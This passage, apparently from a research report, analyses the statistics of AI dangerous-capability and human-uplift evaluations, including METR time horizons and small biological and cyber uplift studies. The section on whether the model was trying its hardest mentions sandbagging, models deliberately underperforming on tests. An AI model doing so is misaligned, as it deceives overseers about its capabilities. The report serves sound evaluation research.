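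The numbers also depend on what the developer means by safe. Kaur's safer model still does harm half as often as the other one, which suits a company claiming to have improved its product. If the safer model never does harm, a clean result is more informative. When the other model's rate is 1%, it would then take 69 prompts instead of 138 to halve the odds that the tested model is the more harmful one. But Kaur's formula only covers how often a model does something under a given procedure. When successes are very rare, a clean result is almost no evidence about whether the model could do it under a better procedure.

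Certifying that one model's harm rate is below a threshold takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models. For a 1% threshold, 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model below 5%. Detecting that a new version has halved a 1% harm rate takes 3,679 prompts per version. AdvBench is large enough for the first task but has only 23% power for the second. A company could therefore have good evidence that its model's harm rate is below 1% but very little evidence that the rate has fallen since last year.

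### Showing that an uplift is small

The rule of three doesn't apply to uplift studies, because some people succeed without AI. To claim that the model adds little, the developer needs an equivalence test. The developer first sets a margin, the smallest uplift that would cause concern, and then tests the null hypothesis that the true uplift is at least that large.

Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points and 75 volunteers work in each arm. Fifteen of them (20%) succeed without AI and 18 (24%) with it. The observed uplift is 4 points, with a standard error of

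√(0.20 × 0.80/75 + 0.24 × 0.76/75) = 6.8 points

The 4-point uplift is only 0.6 standard errors above zero, so it is not statistically significant. It is also only 0.9 standard errors below the 10-point margin, and the developer needs a gap of 1.645 standard errors to rule out an uplift that large at the 5% level. The study therefore doesn't show whether the model helps.

With 300 people per arm and the same success rates, the standard error falls to 3.4 points. The observed uplift is now 1.8 standard errors below the margin, so the developer can rule out a dangerous uplift. The full method, "two one-sided tests", also checks that the model doesn't lower the success rate by more than 10 points. Both checks pass if the 90% confidence interval, here −1.6 to 9.6 points, lies entirely between −10 and 10 points. The upper check is enough when only an increase is dangerous.

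With 1,000 people per arm, the interval would run from about 1 to 7 points. The uplift would be statistically significant but still below the level of concern, a combination that an ordinary significance test can't identify.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence tests for non-significant results, with margins that researchers set in advance and can justify on policy grounds. Setting the margin in advance is essential because a developer who chose it after seeing the data could nearly always find one wide enough to declare the model safe. In the 75-person example, a margin of 16 points would have been enough.

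### Are the trials really independent?

A model that fails 20 tasks 15 times each has produced 300 failures. If the attempts were independent, those failures would rule out success rates above 1%. But if the model either can or can't do a given task, the repeats add almost no information, and the developer has learned only that the share of such tasks the model can do is probably below 14%.

Prompts written from the same template cause a milder version of the problem. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, 299 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to a little over 3%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide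 and recommends modelling the correlation directly. Similarly, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial would require starting afresh with a different tester or random seed.

Even perfectly independent trials support conclusions only about tasks like the ones in the test. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, show that random samples can certify a model's average performance however it works internally. They also prove that testing can't in general guarantee a claim about every task in a large set, because the exceptions may all be among the untested tasks. Their theorem concerns models that are supposed to be always right, but a claim that a model can never help with an attack has the same form. A developer can avoid this problem by making a weaker claim, such as that the model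 succeeds on fewer than 1% of tasks of a stated kind.

### Was the model trying its hardest?

The statistics so far assume that the test brings out the best the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests establish lower bounds on capability. A success proves that the model can do the task, while a failure may only reflect the testers' setup.

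A model can fail a test because its computing budget is too small. Testers usually limit how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model can process during an attempt. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

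A thousand failed attempts at 2 million tokens each would therefore have measured the success rate at that budget very precisely, without showing whether the model could succeed with a larger one. For the same total number of tokens, a developer could run about 1,500 attempts at 2 million tokens or 59 at 50 million. If every attempt failed, the first plan would give an upper bound of 0.2% on the success rate and the second a bound of 5%, but the second is far more informative for a task like "The Last Ones". It isn't necessarily expensive, since attempts in the Irregular study cost AISI about $10 on average at the 50-million limit. A larger budget doesn't always help. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI recommends plotting the score against the budget and treating the score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test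 ends.

A test can also miss a capability because testers didn't find the right prompts, tools or extra training, or because the model might have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described sandbagging as hypothetical and thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. In 2026, Kaur considered it no longer hypothetical, citing research in which language models strategically underperformed on tests.

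One check is to run the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. Suppose a team of attackers gets the dangerous result from 90% of capable models and 10% of acceptable ones. Kaur calculates that a failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the team also gets the result from 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the real ones. Sandbagging would also weaken the check, because the known model might perform at its full ability while the new one deliberately underperforms.

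### Why inability arguments weaken near a threshold

AISI considers the inability argument a good one for systems with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence in it should fall as test results approach a threshold. If a model scores far below the threshold, the test can be somewhat unrealistic and the threshold somewhat misplaced without changing the verdict. Either error could let a dangerous model pass if its score is close to the threshold, and a larger sample corrects neither. Suppose the threshold is 50% of the tasks. If a model solves 10%, the verdict is wrong only if the testers missed at least four-fifths of its ability, but if it solves 45%, missing a tenth is enough.

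Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds low enough to leave room for methods the testers didn't think of. *Safety Cases* makes a similar point with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but even in this case the paper finds it hard to rule out that later additions, such as better tools, could make a system dangerous. It rates inability arguments as weak for much more advanced systems, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

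In 2025, major developers released models with stronger safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the international report of that name. AISI expects developers of more capable systems to rely increasingly on arguments about safeguards, though these will usually still need some claims about what the system can't do, for example that it isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

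## How uncertain are scores from benchmarks and agent tasks with few items?

Writing a new task usually costs a developer much more than running a model again on an existing one, especially if the new task would take a human expert several days to complete. Small test sets therefore often include many attempts at each task. These repeats provide less information than new tasks would, and how much less depends on why the score varies.

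### Repeated attempts and new tasks

Much current practice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written at Anthropic, and later reporting standards build on it. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions, and aims to estimate the model's average success rate over the whole pool.

A score can miss that average for two reasons. The draw may contain unusually easy or hard tasks, which is variance between items. The model may also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, which is variance within items. For a test with *n* items and *K* attempts at each, the variance of the score is

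(*V*between + *V*within/*K*)/*n*

More attempts shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

Miller considers a model whose success rates on different tasks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. *V*between is then 1/12 and *V*within is 1/6. With one attempt at each of 20 tasks, the variance is (1/12 + 1/6)/20 = 0.0125, and its square root, the standard error, is 11.2 percentage points. With ten attempts at each, the variance is (1/12 + 1/60)/20 = 0.005 and the standard error is 7.1 points.

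| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 6.6 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 6.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

The 200 attempts on 20 tasks give a score only as precise as single attempts at 50 different tasks would. Even unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would give a score no more precise than single attempts at 60 different tasks.

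Suppose the developer overlooks this and treats the 200 attempts as independent trials. It will calculate a standard error of 3.5 points, half the true figure. Under a proof-of-safety rule with a threshold of 50%, it would then clear any model that scored 44% or less. A model exactly at the threshold would score that low about a fifth of the time, not 5% of the time as the developer believes. Intervals that are too narrow can therefore lead to false claims that a model is below a threshold, and under a proof-of-hazard rule they produce too many false alarms.

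Repeated attempts can be even less useful on real tasks than in Miller's example. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rates on the mixed third are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, more than three-quarters of the variance in its results comes from differences between tasks. Ten attempts at each of 20 such tasks would then give a standard error of 10 percentage points, compared with 11.2 from one attempt at each. Single attempts at 25 tasks would be as precise as those 200 attempts.

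Repeated attempts are useful when the question is about one particular task. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" is a single item, even though it has many steps. If a model completed it in three of ten attempts, the Wilson 95% interval for its success rate on that network would run from 11% to 60%. A hundred more attempts would make the interval much narrower, but the developer would learn almost nothing more about the model's chances against other networks.

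Miller advises against lowering a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, to reduce the variation within items. With no randomness, the model always gets a true-or-false question right if it would otherwise have done so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would have been right 40% of the time. This removes the variation within items, but in Miller's example it triples the variation between items, from 1/12 to 1/4.

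### Related questions, paired comparisons and power

For a test of *n* questions with one attempt per question and a score of *s*, Miller's standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This assumes the developer drew the questions independently. Many tests break that assumption because they include several questions about the same passage or the same question in several languages.

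Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error. For every pair of questions in the same group, one multiplies the amounts by which the two scores differ from the overall average. One then adds up these products, divides the sum by *n*², and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If the model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within each group always agree, each group counts as a single observation.

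Clustered standard errors can be much larger than ordinary ones. Miller calculated both for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On a mathematics test that poses 250 problems in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

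A developer may also want to know whether a new model is more capable than a predecessor it has already judged to be below a threshold. If both models attempt the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each question. Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, and taking the difference cancels out this shared difficulty. If the two models' success rates have equal variance across questions and a correlation of 0.5, and their answers involve no randomness, this paired analysis halves the variance of the estimated difference without adding questions.

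The number of questions needed to detect a difference of δ between two models is

*n* = (*z*α/2 + *z*β)² × (ω² + σ²A/*K*A + σ²B/*K*B)/δ²

The first bracket is about 2.8 for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. In the second bracket, ω² is the variance between questions of the difference in the two models' true success rates, and each of the other two terms is one model's variance within questions, divided by its number of attempts. If ω² = 1/9 and the answers have no randomness, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions. Miller concludes that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions.

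Tests of advanced abilities are often much smaller. Miller finds that with 198 questions whose answers vary between attempts, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. For a 20-question test, the same formula gives 42 points with one attempt per question, 24 with ten, and 21 with unlimited attempts. If a new model solved 15 percentage points more of the dangerous tasks than its predecessor, a 20-task test would probably not detect the difference.

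### Why the usual error bars fail in small tests

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They expect such tests to become more common as questions become harder to write. Law students and experienced lawyers labelled the 510 contracts in one specialised data set, at an estimated cost of $2 million. FrontierMath has about 300 problems, written with over 60 mathematicians, and some of its 23 categories contain fewer than three problems.

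The failure is easiest to see when a model fails every task. Its score is 0%, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/*n*) = 0, and the interval has no width at all. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval, or a Bayesian credible interval that starts from a uniform prior, in which every success rate is equally plausible. For a test with 20 independent items, the three methods give:

| Tasks solved out of 20 | Usual formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
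|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% | 0.1% to 16% |
| 1 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% | 1% to 24% |
| 10 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% | 30% to 70% |

The choice of interval hardly matters at a score of 50%, but it does when the model almost never succeeds, which is when developers are most likely to claim that a capability is absent. If the threshold were 20% and a model succeeded once, the interval from the usual formula would lie entirely below the threshold, while the other two would include it.

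A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true value. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulating tests with known success rates. They drew 100 success rates at random and, for each rate, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval came close to their stated coverage at every size.

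The miss rate of 7.5%, instead of 5%, is an average over success rates from 0% to 100%, and the rate is much higher when successes are rare. If a model's true success rate is 5% and the developer gives it 20 independent tasks, it will fail all of them 36% of the time. Each time, the usual formula will give an interval that contains only 0%. The formula's 95% intervals therefore contain the true rate only 64% of the time, and nearly all the misses make the model look less capable than it is.

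Two popular alternatives also have drawbacks. The bootstrap estimates how much a score varies by resampling the observed results at random. If all 20 attempts failed, every resample contains only failures, so the interval again has zero width. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often described as exact, is wider than necessary, which favours the developer under a rule that requires proof of hazard.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formulas work well with thousands of independent questions, but they don't say how many questions are enough to make the formulas reliable. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse in large tests. They therefore disagree with Miller only about small tests, and both sides want error bars. Wilson's formula doesn't correct for repeated attempts at the same task. A developer who enters 200 attempts on 20 tasks as 200 trials will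 still get an interval that is far too narrow.

### Hierarchical Bayesian methods

When Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with related questions, intervals based on clustered standard errors also had poor coverage in small samples. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the groups of related questions had the right coverage at every sample size. This kind of model is called hierarchical because it describes the results at several levels at once.

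The model gives the AI system an overall success rate θ and each group of questions its own rate, which varies around θ. The smaller the parameter *d*, the more the groups' rates differ. The analyst starts with broad prior distributions for θ and *d*, then uses the test results to work out which combinations of the two are plausible. The resulting credible interval for θ accounts for variation both between groups and within them.

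The same model can describe repeated attempts if each task is treated as a group. The correlation between two attempts at the same task is 1/(*d* + 1). Miller's example, with success rates ranging evenly from 0% to 100%, corresponds to θ = 50% and *d* = 2, which gives a correlation of one-third. The correction that Kaur uses for related prompts then gives 200 attempts on 20 tasks an effective sample size of 200/(1 + 9 × 1/3) = 50, as before. By contrast, the hierarchical model estimates the correlation from the data and includes the uncertainty in that estimate in the interval.

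A hierarchical model also uses results from the other tasks to estimate each task's success rate. With the same values of θ and *d*, the best estimate is 8% for a task that the AI model failed ten times out of ten, and 33% for a task that it failed on its only attempt, because one failure is weak evidence.

AISI's software framework HiBayES applies hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluations, including those with small test sets. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a simpler Bayesian method for short mathematics tests. It recommends sampling more answers until the credible interval is narrow enough, and treating two models as different only if their intervals don't overlap. Neither rule suits tests for dangerous capabilities very well. Sampling more answers to the same questions can't remove the variance between questions. The overlap rule is strict, equivalent to a significance level of about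 0.6% for two equally precise scores, so a developer who followed it could miss a real increase in a dangerous capability from one model to the next.

Bayesian results also depend on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the test results determine the error bars, and they warn that a more opinionated prior can introduce bias. If a model fails 20 independent tasks, a uniform prior gives an upper limit of 16% on its success rate. An analyst who already thought success very unlikely, as if they had seen 98 earlier failures, would get an upper limit of 3% from the same test. That prior could be reasonable for a model much like its predecessor, but dangerous for one that is much more capable.

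The tool described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) mostly uses conventional rather than Bayesian methods, although one of the paper's recommendations for confidence intervals favours a Bayesian approach. According to the paper, reporting no uncertainty at all is a far greater risk. The paper leaves open whether people would take well-calibrated error bars into account when making decisions.

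### The case of METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure shows how much a result can depend on a few tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human. The model usually finishes much faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

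METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. Where it can, it pays professionals to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it can't, a researcher estimates the time. The model then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours has an 80% time horizon of three hours.

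METR's confidence intervals account for the difference between items and trials. According to METR (2026), its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The bootstrap resamples families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, so eight attempts at one task are not counted as eight separate tasks.

Most of the 230 tasks are too easy to show the limits of the strongest models. After METR expanded the suite in January 2026, it had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. None was longer than 30 hours.

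Adding long tasks to METR's suite reduced the uncertainty for a while. In its January note on the method's limitations, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end was more than four times the estimate, and the expanded suite cut that ratio to 2.3. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, later reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper end was more than five times the estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks and to a test that the best models have nearly exhausted.

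A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated 50% time horizon. METR recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that it has published. For most models, the horizon changed by no more than about 10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the published tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on any of the published tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

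The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In another check, METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, because removing those failures makes the curve steeper. *How to game the METR plot* criticises an earlier estimate of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model solved almost 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but none between two and four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

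The estimates of how long tasks take people add uncertainty that the intervals leave out. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty and found that the intervals widened by 14%. Counting the attempts that people had failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so the direction of the overall error is unclear. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

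Human time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for an AI model. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* notes that tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty, which METR's curve does not account for. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

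The two decision rules would lead to opposite conclusions about Opus 4.6 if a developer had set a capability threshold at any horizon between 5.3 and 66 hours, such as 40 hours, which is about a working week.

Stronger models have made the problem worse. In its February progress report, METR described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. On such a suite, a developer could show that a model had passed 40 hours only by extending the curve beyond the longest task. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

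## What could the smaller human uplift studies have detected?

Most early uplift studies had fewer participants than METR's suite has tasks. Two published tables compare these studies. One is in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, which reports inadequate samples and missing control groups. The other is in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a report on a much larger study at Amazon. Neither table gives the smallest effect each study could have detected, but the published results are enough to estimate it for most of them. The estimates below assume a one-sided 5% test and 80% power.

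### RAND's red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an experiment at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Teams of three played terrorists planning a biological attack. RAND gave some teams only the internet and gave others one of two language models from summer 2023 as well. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale, and RAND combined the two scores into a single score for viability.

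The main comparison in RAND's study used 12 of its 15 teams. The four teams without AI averaged 3.52 points and the eight with it averaged 3.30. The difference of −0.22 points had a P value of 0.64, and RAND concluded that the models could not help teams plan such an attack.

Mouton and colleagues published every team's score, so the sensitivity of the comparison is easy to work out. The scores had a variance of 0.34 among the teams without AI and 0.99 among those with it. The standard error of the difference is therefore

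√(0.34/4 + 0.99/8) = 0.46 points

The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect in the RAND study runs from −1.2 to +0.8 points, and the minimum detectable effect is about 1.2 points. For the study to detect an effect reliably, AI would have had to raise the average plan's score from 3.5 to about 4.7, on a scale where 3 means significant flaws and 5 means several modest flaws. If AI had added half a point, the study would have had about a one in four chance of detecting it. Reaching 80% power for that effect would have taken about 40 teams per arm, or 240 people in total.

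The teams differed from each other by far more than that. RAND gave AI to three extra teams with unusual backgrounds, and on the same scenario they scored 1.3, 2.1 and 5.2. The 5.2 is somewhat generous, because that team finished late and its plan skipped the formal review that lowered most scores. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up probably mattered more than its access to AI, and proposed that future studies use more teams with more uniform skills.

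The scores are better evidence for RAND's conclusion than the P value is. None of the 11 teams with AI produced a plan that the experts rated satisfactory, which required a score of 7. By the exact version of the rule of three, zero successes in 11 attempts rules out only success rates above 24%, but the best plan scored 5.2, so the true rate was probably much lower. This evidence applies to the models as RAND's teams used them, and one of the two models refused to answer many detailed questions.

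### OpenAI's study and the Bonferroni dispute

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Each half was split at random into two groups of 25, one using GPT-4 and the internet, the other only the internet. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone attempted five research tasks, and graders who didn't know who had used AI scored the answers out of 10.

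Accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. OpenAI ran one-sided tests with a Bonferroni correction, found no significant difference, and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, which would have required no correction.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, called this footnote "extremely dubious". He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who run many unrelated tests without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one succeeds. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that AI makes people more accurate, and the simplest test of it gave a significant result. Marcus thought OpenAI had hidden a real effect by applying the correction, probably out of inexperience rather than on purpose.

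Correcting for multiple comparisons greatly reduced the study's power. OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups, for a total of 50 comparisons. If it corrected for all 50, each had to be significant at the 0.1% level. With 25 people per arm, that raises the minimum detectable effect from about 0.7 standard deviations to about 1.2, and cuts the power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation from 54% to 8%.

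OpenAI's choice is partly defensible, because researchers who measure 50 things and then decide which was the main question can easily fool themselves, and the footnote doesn't show that total accuracy was the main outcome from the start. But testing total accuracy once in each group, with no correction, would have produced a false alarm at most about 10% of the time. That seems acceptable for a study that OpenAI itself described as a possible "tripwire". OpenAI also acknowledged in its discussion that false negatives may be much worse than false positives when the aim is to measure risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends publishing both corrected and uncorrected P values, and Marcus wanted a larger follow-up with more experts and a single test registered in advance.

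Marcus's other statistical argument is weaker. On all five tasks, more experts in the GPT-4 group than in the group without it scored at least 8 out of 10. Marcus compared this to five coins all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if chance had put a few of the stronger experts in the GPT-4 group, they would have raised its results on every task.

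With 25 people per arm, even a large difference on a single task can fail to reach significance. On one task, four experts with GPT-4 reached 8 out of 10, compared with one expert without it. This fourfold increase was not significant. Under Fisher's exact test, six experts with GPT-4 would have had to reach that score for the difference to be significant.

If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, it also allows a rough estimate of the minimum detectable effect in points. In a study of this size, a difference must be at least 1.68 standard errors above zero to be significant without correction. The standard error was therefore at most 0.52 points, and the minimum detectable effect at most 1.3 points. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the experts' uplift could be as high as 1.8 points, about twice the observed gain. OpenAI's phrase "at most" describes the estimated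 uplift, and the data don't rule out a much larger one.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the same differences could have been statistically significant in both studies with many more participants. In OpenAI's study, that would have been evidence of uplift. In RAND's study, the teams with AI scored slightly lower, so a significant result would have been evidence that AI made the plans worse.

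OpenAI said that it had enough participants to detect only very large effects. It gave cost and time as reasons, and said it also wanted as few participants as possible because each one learns something about making biological weapons, a concern that most fields don't have.

### Meta's Llama 3 tests

Meta tested whether its Llama 3 405B model helped people break into computer systems. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 62 employees took part, 31 experts in offensive security and 31 novices. They first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and the model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports no significant increase in the share who completed the challenge, and marginal benefits for novices.

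In this design each person is their own control, so only volunteers who succeed on one challenge and fail the other provide evidence about AI's effect. If AI never causes anyone to fail, a significant result requires at least five novices who succeed only with AI, because the chance of all five differences favoring AI would be 1 in 32 if AI had no effect. For an 80% chance of seeing at least five such novices among 31, the true uplift must be about 21 percentage points. In practice, some people will do worse on the second challenge for reasons unrelated to AI. If 20% of novices succeed unaided and each novice's two results are independent, the minimum detectable effect rises to about 30 points, an increase in the success rate from 20% to 50%.

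Wan and colleagues likewise warn that "only large effect sizes can be detected", because success rates varied so much and other factors may have interfered. One such factor is that everyone used AI second, on a different challenge and after an hour or more of practice that could have made them better or tired them out. If the second challenge was slightly harder, that would have hidden some uplift, even with more volunteers. Meta could have avoided the problem by giving half of the volunteers AI first and varying the order of the challenges.

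Meta also ran an uplift test for chemical and biological weapons and found no significant effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists the number of participants as not provided, so we can't estimate what that test could have detected.

### Anthropic's trial of attack planning

In 2025 Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons, with or without one of its models. Each group had 8 to 10 people, according to Gupta and colleagues. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* marks only the Opus 4 result as statistically significant, although Gupta and colleagues list the trial's statistics as purely descriptive.

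With so few people, the minimum detectable effect is 1.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Converting this to a ratio requires knowing how widely the scores varied, but the trial's two significance results give a range. An increase of 70% was not significant and one of 153% was, so the smallest significant increase lay between them. To be detected 80% of the time, a true increase must be about 1.5 times the smallest significant increase. The trial's minimum detectable effect was therefore a ratio of between about 2 and 3.3, assuming the arms were similar in size and their scores varied by similar amounts.

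This trial would usually have failed to detect a 50% increase in scores. It also doesn't show that Opus 4 helps more than Sonnet 4, even though only Opus 4 had a significant effect. The difference between the two models was 0.83 times the control arm's average, only slightly larger than the difference between Sonnet 4 and the control arm (0.70 times that average), which was not significant.

Still, the trial's positive result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. Two other Anthropic trials in the table of *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, with 8 and 10 people per arm, found no significant effect. They could have missed any effect smaller than about 1.2 standard deviations.

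### Five people per arm

In the smallest of the studies, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three people with AI and one without it completed the work on their first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. Tests confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without.

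With five people per arm, Fisher's exact test gives a significant result only if the arms differ by at least four successes. The observed difference of two on the first attempt has a P value of 0.26. If 20% of people succeed unaided, the study would have only a 74% chance of a significant result even if AI made everyone succeed, so no effect could reach 80% power at that baseline. The staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate of both arms and left less room for AI to make a difference.

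The paper defends small studies by arguing that formal hypothesis tests make little sense in this field, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. It recommends that researchers instead record in detail how people use the AI and where they go wrong. In an earlier version of the experiment, such observation revealed a problem that a success rate would have hidden. The model, which could see and speak, repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

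This is a good reason to watch people closely, and the pilot's observations would be useful even without a control arm. But it is a poor argument against statistical power, because if people vary a great deal, researchers need more of them to estimate AI's average effect. Even by the paper's own account, larger studies are better, other things being equal. Its suggested size for the AI arm is about the inverse of the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure, which is 100 people for an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up.

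The paper also says that nobody currently uses uplift studies for "go/no-go" decisions that need a single clear answer, which understates what developers do with them. Developers need a verdict on each model, and they can't learn how often AI turns failure into success from a description of how ten people worked.

### A large effect in a study of 57 novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. Some allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one coding task, either with or without AI.

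Zhang and colleagues report that novices' accuracy rose from roughly 5% to over 17% with AI, a factor of about 3.5. Their headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which overstates the increase in accuracy. At 5% accuracy the odds of a right answer are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which fits the reported increase.

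The interval implies a standard error of about 0.245 on the logarithm of the odds ratio. An effect of 2.49 standard errors corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.8, so this study could have detected an increase in accuracy from 5% to about 9%. Much of this sensitivity comes from having each of the ten people answer many questions and from comparing people with themselves, which removes the differences in ability that dominated RAND's results. But this design also means that the findings for most of the task sets rest on the same ten people, who may not resemble other novices.

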